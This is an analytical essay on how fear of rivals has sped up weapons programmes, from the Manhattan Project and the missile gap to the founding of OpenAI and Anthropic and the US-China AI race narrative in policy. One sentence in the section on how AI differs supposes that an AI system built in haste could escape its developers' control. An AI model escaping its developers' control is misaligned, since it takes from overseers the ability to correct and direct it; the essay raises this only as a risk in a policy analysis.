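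Security officers had a file that falsely accused Rotblat of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog mentions that a biographer has suggested other motives for his departure. The secrecy kept his colleagues from discussing the one resignation that might have made them reconsider.

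A project that began as a defence against Germany ended with the bombing of Japan, which had no serious atomic programme. Belfield thinks the project may also have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. He reasons that few governments would have spent 0.4% of GDP on such a project in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up quickly only by stealing American secrets. This is plausible, but the decade is a guess. It assumes that the Cold War would not have given governments another reason to build the bomb, and Groves's remark suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union was already a reason for some officials.

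### The bomber gap and the missile gap

After the Second World War, American officials knew little about what the Soviet Union was building. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) explains that the CIA had few well-placed human sources there in the mid-1950s. American intelligence first overestimated Soviet long-range bombers and then intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another.

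| | American estimate | Soviet force | American force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers | Hundreds of long-range bombers (1954–57) | 30 M-4 bombers (1956) | Built up to more than 2,500 bombers (1954–57) |
| ICBMs | Several hundred by 1960–61 and thousands later in the decade (1958 forecast) | 4 (1961) | About 40 (1961) |

The bomber figures are rough. Belfield gives no source for them, and the Soviet figure counts only one type of aircraft. The missile figures come from Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst. He took the 1961 numbers from a secret intelligence estimate that he described in a memoir decades later.

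In July 1956 the CIA began sending U-2 spy planes deep into Soviet airspace. The writer John D. Gresham says the flights exposed the bomber gap as a myth within weeks.

Fear of a missile gap lasted longer. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), dates the first national estimate of Soviet guided missiles to 1954 and the real alarm to 1957. That August the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test. It launched Sputnik in October, and in November a panel of advisers claimed in the Gaither Report that the United States faced a missile gap.

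This gap was a comparison between the missiles that the United States planned to build and those that analysts expected the Soviets to build. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates of Soviet missiles reasonable but wrong. The CIA is hardly a neutral judge of its own work, but its analysts had some excuse, because they had just underestimated the Soviets and had good reason to fear doing so again. David (2020), a historian of American efforts to track Soviet missiles, describes how the United States had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik.

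The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He could probably have built many more than he did, and American analysts had based their forecasts on that capacity.

Ellsberg and his colleagues feared that a large Soviet missile force could destroy most American bombers on the ground, which would let Moscow blackmail the United States or attack it without fear of retaliation. The new estimate was four missiles, too few to do this. Ellsberg also began to doubt that Soviet leaders were seeking to conquer the world, because they had passed up the only period in which they might have gained such an advantage.

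Several people gained from the belief in a missile gap. Khrushchev gained prestige because people thought he had missiles that he didn't have. John F. Kennedy blamed the gap on the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 presidential campaign, though it is still unclear how far he believed in it himself. An employee of the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, later recalled press reports of hundreds of Soviet launchers when the United States supposedly had none. The army and navy doubted that the gap existed, but officials sidelined their objections.

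The effects of the missile gap are less clear. An American ICBM test failed in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet one, so the United States was already building these missiles before the panic. Belfield estimates that the fear brought their development and stockpiling forward by about five years. Some acceleration seems likely, but this figure is also a guess. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the arrival of ICBMs left presidents with only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. This is perhaps the closest the missile gap comes to showing a loss of safety as well as faster development.

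The United States went on to deploy about a thousand ICBMs during the 1960s, even though the 1961 estimate had shown that the missile gap did not exist. Officials at first classified the estimate above Top Secret, which kept most of the people arguing about the gap from learning this.

Exposing the bluff created a new problem. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let the Soviets know the United States was aware they were bluffing. He spoke during a Soviet Communist Party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. Belfield thinks Khrushchev took the speech as a deliberate humiliation and that it may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. He also links it to the test of the largest nuclear bomb in history, but that test came only nine days after the speech, so preparations must have begun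 earlier.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead. The Gilpatric speech doesn't fit that prediction well, because the Soviets later built up their missile force. A state that learns it is far behind may decide to catch up, especially if its rival has announced the gap in public.

Fear did not prevent all cooperation, however. In 1960 and 1961, researchers connected with a seminar at Harvard and MIT wrote several of the founding works on arms control. The seminar's members worried about nuclear weapons at least as much as about the Soviets. Many went into government and later contributed to the first US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear arms, in 1972.

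### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union misjudged the American biological weapons programme. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that he was ending the programme, and his administration destroyed the weapons. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders thought that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat. At least partly for this reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

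According to a disputed claim, American intelligence encouraged the Soviet mistake by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports that secret American work was continuing, perhaps in the hope that the Soviets would waste money in response. Such an operation would have backfired badly, but it is hard to tell how much difference any false reports made. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and had its own military reasons to want them. It could also explain away any lack of evidence, because a hidden programme can look much the same from outside as no programme at all.

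The Soviet programme also acquired its own supporters. In a reply to readers of his essay, Belfield writes that the Soviet officials, soldiers and factories that depended on biological weapons had the power to lobby for more, and that they shaped what leaders thought the country needed. He contrasts this with the United States, where Nixon's decision removed most of the people with such an interest. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later said that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in 1991.

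This case is the most relevant to whether fear blocks agreements. The convention was already in place, and it had no inspections that could have reassured a suspicious government. Believing that the other side would cheat was enough to make it seem sensible to sign and then cheat. But the Soviet Union might have cheated anyway, and the people who broke the treaty had an obvious reason to blame American behaviour.

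### When governments underestimated a rival

The same programme is also a warning against complacency. In the 1970s, it would have been a serious mistake to conclude that the Soviets were honouring the treaty just because breaking it seemed pointless. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but they did not grasp the programme's scale until a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

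American officials also misjudged the Soviet atomic bomb. They expected it to take about a decade, but the Soviets first tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield attributes the speed to espionage. He also partly blames a lack of American interest for the failure of early plans for international control of atomic energy. Officials who expect a long monopoly have less reason to negotiate before it ends.

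Germany underestimated its rivals as well. Its leaders thought it extremely unlikely that anyone, including the Americans, would build a bomb during the war, and its intelligence services apparently knew nothing of the enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington state. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, so it escaped the worst consequences of this mistake.

It is hard to tell from these examples which error is more common. One reader objected that Belfield had based his essay on two cases that supported his conclusion and mentioned the opposite ones only briefly. Belfield agreed that the essay could not establish a general pattern and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. A fair count would have to include every weapons programme that governments tried to assess, including those they judged correctly, which tend to get less attention.

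### Who gains from a foreign threat?

Intelligence agencies can make honest mistakes, but in *Myths of Empire* (1991) the political scientist Jack Snyder explains why some mistakes about rivals last. A hostile foreign policy benefits some groups much more than others. An armed service or an arms manufacturer may gain a great deal while each taxpayer loses only a little, so the groups that gain campaign harder. They often know more about the foreign threat than their critics do, and outsiders find it hard to check their claims.

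Such groups are rarely strong enough to get their way alone, so they trade support. Snyder's best-known example is Germany before the First World War. The navy and heavy industry wanted a fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. The army wanted plans for a rapid attack. Each group accepted what the others wanted, and together their policies gave Germany more enemies than it could handle. To win public support, they described the country's rivals as implacable but easy to intimidate. Some leaders came to believe this, and others could not abandon it once voters believed it. Snyder thinks the problem is worst where a few such groups share power and milder in democracies, where the people these policies hurt have more influence.

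His theory fits parts of the missile gap quite well. The US Air Force stood to gain from a larger missile force, outsiders could not easily challenge secret estimates, and a president who had campaigned on the gap would have found it awkward to cancel the missiles. The theory does not explain the early fear of a German bomb, since refugees like Szilard had little to gain except safety from Hitler. It fits better by 1944, because the Manhattan Project had become a huge organisation whose leaders wanted to finish their work.

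A self-interested warning can still be true, though. The army and navy competed with the air force for money, so they had an interest in doubting the missile gap, and they happened to be right. Compton had an interest in exaggerating the German threat in 1942, but he also lacked the information that would have shown him he was wrong. Snyder's theory is most useful for deciding whose claims need independent checking.

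Rendall and colleagues apply Snyder's argument to AI. Much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies, which understand AI better than most officials and would gain from policies that help them compete. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some lobbyists believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

### Where AI is different

The United States could use planes and satellites to settle the argument over missiles because missiles are large and can be counted. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. AI advances may also be easier to fake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could pretend to have made an advance and lead others to spend heavily on something that may be impossible. A bluff about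 AI might last longer than Khrushchev's, which lasted about four years.

In other ways, AI is easier to observe than a secret weapon. Anyone can try a model that a company has released. Large computing centres are hard to hide, and Belfield suggests watching for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, much as Peierls watched the German physics journals. These signs could reveal a large project but not its purpose, because the same computing centre can serve ordinary customers or train a system meant to dominate a rival.

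The possible mistake is also different, because Chinese companies really are building advanced AI, whereas Germany had no bomb programme and the Soviet Union had almost no ICBMs. Someone who says that China is racing to AGI could still be wrong about how close it is, how much its government is involved or what it intends. That claim is harder to disprove than one about the number of missiles at a launch site.

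Atomic bombs had no customers, so when the German threat disappeared, the Manhattan Project needed another justification, which the war with Japan provided. AI companies already compete for customers, so they would have a reason to continue even if their fear of China turned out to be groundless. A government-run "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which some Americans have proposed, would be closer to the older cases, because the state would be paying for it largely out of fear of a rival.

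Overestimating or underestimating a rival might also do more harm with AI. Unlike a missile, which stays in its silo until someone launches it, an AI system built in response to an exaggerated threat could escape its developers' control. A country that has underestimated a rival's missiles can usually build more of its own, as the Soviets eventually did, but it might never catch up in AI if a small lead compounds.

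## Did fear of rivals help create the leading AI companies?

Much of the correspondence between the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is public because co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines court exhibits with messages that OpenAI published in its own defence. Both sides chose what to release, so the record has gaps, but the founders wrote most of it years before the lawsuit. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026), a jury and judge rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

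### A counterweight to Google

In 2015 OpenAI's future founders worried about DeepMind more than any other company. Google had bought the London AI laboratory the year before. That May Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. OpenAI launched that December.

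Musk gives a more personal reason. He testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. This is Musk's account of a private conversation. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of the insult. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he also told the court he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which in his view had all the money, computers and talent.

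Fear of Google soon affected how much money OpenAI promised and how much it paid. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because the smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The non-profit raised far less. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk gave under $45 million and that other donors gave just over twice that. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers huge counteroffers. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000.

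In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that nobody could build such an AI yet because key ideas were missing. Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. Musk's preference for overestimating competitors, like Richard Perle's advice to arm when in doubt about the Soviets, ignores how the competitor might respond.

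In the summer of 2017 Sutskever told Musk that new ways of linking processors had increased the minimum size of a competitive computing cluster by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, and he estimated that Google's Brain research team had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and eventually an "overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He thought OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by continuing to publish its research. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was heading for certain failure, and he left the board the next month. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company to raise billions of dollars, and it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times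 their investment.

Rivalry with Google was only part of the reason for this change, and it explains OpenAI's hurry better than its need for money. Sutskever thought AGI would need enormous computing power whoever else was trying to build it, so OpenAI would have needed far more money even without a rival.

The founders also saw that a race would be dangerous. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" view, reversing the Cold War slogan. OpenAI's charter, published that April, promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI. But Altman's early emails show a conflict between safety and getting started. He promised to support regulation aggressively, then suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the new organisation was under way.

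### Better us than someone worse

The founders soon came to distrust each other as well as DeepMind. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but pointed out that Musk's plan would let him become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk ended the negotiations nine minutes later.

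Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3, left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. The Decoder reports that he says he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. Fortune reports that the group also worried about OpenAI putting commercial products ahead of safety. The journalist Keach Hagey, whose account The Decoder summarises, writes that Amodei also clashed personally with Brockman and felt that his colleagues left him out of important meetings.

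The evidence about Anthropic is weaker than the evidence about OpenAI. Much of it comes from interviews that Amodei gave years later, as the head of a competitor, and it shows distrust of an employer more than fear that a rival would win. Still, both companies' founders seem to have reasoned in roughly the same way:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. How well it goes depends on who builds it.
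3. We would be more careful than the people now in front.
4. So we should build it first, or at least stay close enough to influence whoever does.

Anthropic denies that Amodei ever claimed that only his company could build safe and powerful AI, according to Fortune (2025). But the argument for starting a rival company doesn't require that claim. It works for anyone who trusts themselves somewhat more than they trust the leader, so people who come to distrust the newest company can use it to start another. Business Today (2026) reports that Amodei asked in an interview that year why he should argue with people he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share, when each side could do its own thing.

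Musk launched another AI company, xAI, in 2023. At the trial he argued that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit company. The judge told the lawyers that Musk was building a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

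These decisions added well-funded competitors. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the verdict. Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon by September 2023, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Google, which OpenAI's founders had set out to counter, was funding a competitor to OpenAI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can sharply raise the risk of disaster. However, the model assumes that all teams have the same motives, whereas these founders expected to be more careful than their rivals.

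### Did OpenAI use China to raise money?

OpenAI's founders were thinking about China as well as Google. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about Beijing's plans for AI. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company and then, at an unknown date, to a "government project". The emails, which are public, show a fear of theft but don't mention a Chinese project to build AGI.

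Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made a more serious allegation in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which they discuss in the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), they report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for evidence, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project, and one of them later called it a "sales pitch".

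This doesn't prove that Altman lied. He may have believed a rumour, and failing to find a secret programme doesn't rule one out. But he was asking for billions of dollars, so it was up to him to provide evidence. He was reportedly in much the same position as Arthur Compton, who warned of a German bomb in 1942 without any intelligence about Germany. This time, officials checked the claim, and OpenAI raised its billions from private investors. If the report is accurate, Altman tried unsuccessfully to use fear of China to speed up AI.

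Farrow and Marantz also describe a "countries plan", which PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI could instead make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to fund OpenAI because not doing so becomes "kind of dangerous".

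A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose access to a company's AI costs a government 4. A government that has it alone gains 10 at its rival's expense, and if both have it, neither gains anything. The payoffs are as follows, with the row government's payoff first:

| | Rival doesn't pay | Rival pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't pay | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| Pay | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each government does better by paying, whatever its rival does. So both pay and end up worse off than if neither had, while the company collects 8. This works even if neither government is hostile at the start, because the offer itself gives each a reason to fear the other.

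OpenAI calls this description of its discussions "ridiculous" and says that people at most discussed, in general terms, frameworks that might encourage countries to cooperate. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but his account isn't the only evidence. It seems likely that people at OpenAI discussed some such plan, though how close they came to carrying it out is still disputed.

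If OpenAI's staff did stop the plan, they had an advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos, because they could discuss their objections and threaten to leave together. Joseph Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why.

### Did ChatGPT make Google hurry?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had offered it to the public only in limited tests. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In April it merged DeepMind with its Brain research team.

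The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT led Google to release a chatbot earlier. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT sped up Google's research, because Google had built LaMDA before ChatGPT came out and may only have released existing work sooner. The merger could have had a more lasting effect on research, but Google might also have combined two expensive teams to avoid duplicating work. Ten weeks is a short time to test the safety of a new product, though Google could have done much of the testing while it was holding LaMDA back.

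Google also had an ordinary commercial reason to respond to ChatGPT, since people might use a chatbot instead of its search engine. Its response is therefore good evidence that one company's release can hasten another's, but poor evidence that fear of a rival's AGI was the cause. In Gan's model, too, companies speed up largely to win customers from each other.

ChatGPT may also have encouraged Musk to start a competitor, xAI, which he launched the year after ChatGPT came out. Courthouse News reports that an OpenAI lawyer told the jury Musk "didn't like that one bit" when ChatGPT became a household name. But a lawyer's account of an opponent's motives is weak evidence, and Musk had already complained to Altman about OpenAI's direction in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

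By 2025 Hassabis, whose lead had frightened OpenAI's founders, seems to have felt that his own competitors left him no choice but to keep racing. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that December about a conversation with Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Russell, Hassabis told him they were in a race "that they couldn't pull out of". This account is second-hand, and Russell was a paid witness for Musk's side.

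### Would someone else have built it anyway?

The founders could reply that AGI was coming with or without them. It is fairly plausible that Google would have built it anyway, since it had plenty of money and computers and was publishing far more AI research than OpenAI. But even then, OpenAI could make AGI arrive sooner, partly because its work could help the company it was competing with. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that Google's DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to produce new results. If companies like OpenAI bring AGI forward by several years, alignment researchers have that much less time to work.

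They could also reply that a careful company makes the race safer by taking part. Suppose the leader on its own would build AGI with a 20% risk of disaster. A more careful newcomer joins, and both hurry. The risk is now 25% if the leader wins and 15% if the newcomer does. If *q* is the newcomer's chance of winning, the overall risk is 25 − 10*q* per cent, which is below the original 20% only if *q* is more than one half. More generally, joining the race lowers the risk only when

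*q* > *h* / *d*,

where *h* is the risk that hurrying adds and *d* is how much safer the newcomer's project is than the leader's.

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why being more careful than the leader is not enough to justify joining the race. A newcomer that is unlikely to win has to be much safer than the leader or speed up the race very little. Musk wrote in February 2018 that even with Tesla's money, OpenAI would have only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. If he was right, OpenAI's place in the race would have been hard to justify by its chance of winning.

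A company can also help without winning if its rivals copy its precautions. Anthropic hopes for this kind of "race to the top", and there is some evidence of one, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published similar frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused the change, because all three face similar pressure from regulators. He also argues that Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals in building the systems it considers dangerous in order to influence them, but that as it takes more of their business, they have less reason to copy it.

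OpenAI and Anthropic have employed many safety researchers, who can study the most advanced models directly. This benefit has to be compared with what the same people could have done at Google or a university, perhaps with more time before AGI arrived.

Musk's lawsuit revealed much more about OpenAI's reactions to DeepMind than about DeepMind's reactions to OpenAI. Google's internal records could settle some of the remaining questions. Its budgets and hiring plans from before and after December 2015 would show whether OpenAI's launch made Google spend more. Its release schedules from autumn 2022 would show whether it had already planned to launch a chatbot in early 2023, and its testing records would show whether it dropped any checks to launch sooner.

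Researchers could also check how often separate teams independently made the same advance at about the same time. If the teams were usually within a few months of each other, removing one company would have delayed progress only a little. To test the claim of a race to the top, researchers could look for precautions that rivals adopted after Anthropic did but before any regulator asked for them, and for internal documents that give Anthropic's example as the reason.

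## How did Washington come to see AI as a race with China, and what did that change?

American officials began to worry about losing an AI race to China in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan was good evidence of Beijing's ambition but much weaker evidence of a race to AGI, which is a more specific goal.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces what happened next. Liu, who wrote the article, drew on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper she or he co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, so the two are really one critical account. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The article and paper give technology companies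 a prominent role, while *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) gives more of the responsibility to governments and policy commentators.

### From a Chinese plan to an American strategy

Technology companies soon used China as an argument against regulation at home. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. According to his notes for the hearing, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he also planned to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, found the same argument in disputes over competition law and data privacy.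 Most of these disputes had little to do with the most advanced AI.

Defence contractors used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies stood to gain from such warnings, though these figures don't prove that the warnings won them the work.

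In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told the government that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Some people who worked on these questions later joined the Biden administration, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

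ChatGPT came out the next month, and several officials grew more worried about AGI. They thought it might arrive soon and suddenly, and give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. If so, chips were the obvious thing to withhold from China, which could not easily make the best ones itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who recalled that every private conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. The officials also worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but keeping ahead of China mattered more to them.

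Three influential appeals followed in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essays in which he argued that the free world's survival depended on reaching superintelligence before China. He called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power plants, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial reason to promote the build-out, though he may also have started it because he believes his own argument. Later that year Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in exchange for becoming democracies. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan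 Project-like program" to build AGI. Altman had reportedly claimed in 2017 that China had such a programme.

### The same race with a different finish line

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to remove rules that China might not have matched. R1 came out too late to affect the decision, so this can only have been a justification after the fact. On 21 January, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

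The administration published its own strategy, an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opens with the statement that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. In the plan, the administration promises to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage state laws on AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the armed forces.

But the goal had changed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology. Selling chips abroad helps the United States in a contest for market share, whereas a contest to build AGI first is a reason to withhold them. So although the Biden and Trump administrations described the race with China in much the same words, they reached nearly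 opposite conclusions about exporting chips.

Companies with opposing interests could also use those words. Anthropic cited China when it asked for tighter export controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, who says it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

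### Why would fewer rules help America win?

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". A little algebra shows what it assumes. Suppose a rule delays American developers by *t* months, each month of lead is worth *v* to national security, and the rule prevents harm worth *r*. Dropping it makes the country safer only if

*v* × *t* > *r*.

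Abiri doubts that *v* is large, because leads in AI don't last. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. On MATH, a test of competition problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. China may have caught up less than these numbers suggest, since the gap on any test shrinks as both models approach full marks. Even so, it seems unlikely that a few months gained by skipping a safety rule would produce a lasting advantage.

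He also thinks that *t* is often small, and that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, which may not be a good guide to AI. But if he is right about *t*, removing precautions to compete with China makes the country less safe while barely speeding up its AI development.

The companies used the argument widely in their responses to a government request for comments on the Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times to argue for building data centres faster, loosening copyright rules for training data and providing relief from state laws. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment. But Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models for threats to national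 security. Fear of China can therefore support some kinds of oversight, particularly when the danger is that an enemy might misuse or steal a model.

### Two fights over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. It is hard to say whether the China argument changed the result.

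In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which technology lobbyists had supported by citing China. The ban never became law, and states kept their power to regulate AI even though many members of both parties said they wanted to beat China.

After this defeat, the industry spent more on politics. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta set up two political funds of its own and pays for the American Edge Project, a campaign group that has run television ads about the race with China.

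### The order Trump postponed

The clearest case came in May 2026. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it widely. Officials drafted an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing before release. The draft explicitly ruled out a licensing scheme. On 21 May, the White House called off the signing ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives due to attend were already flying to Washington.

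Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, telling reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press, 2026). Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) gives the same reason.

Sacks had phoned the president that morning. He had left his White House post in March and had reportedly told officials earlier in the week that he wouldn't oppose the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that he was concerned voluntary testing could turn into licensing in practice, slow down American companies and give China the lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies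 that develop AI, also called Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order, so AI companies disagreed with each other as well as with the government.

Twelve days later, Trump signed a version of the order with a shorter testing period. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes the earlier versions, and Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) describes the final one.

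| Order | What companies share | Required? | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Safety test results for models above a set capability | Yes | Before release |
| Draft, May 2026 | The model itself | No | 14 to 90 days before release |
| Signed order, June 2026 | The model itself | No | Up to 30 days before release |

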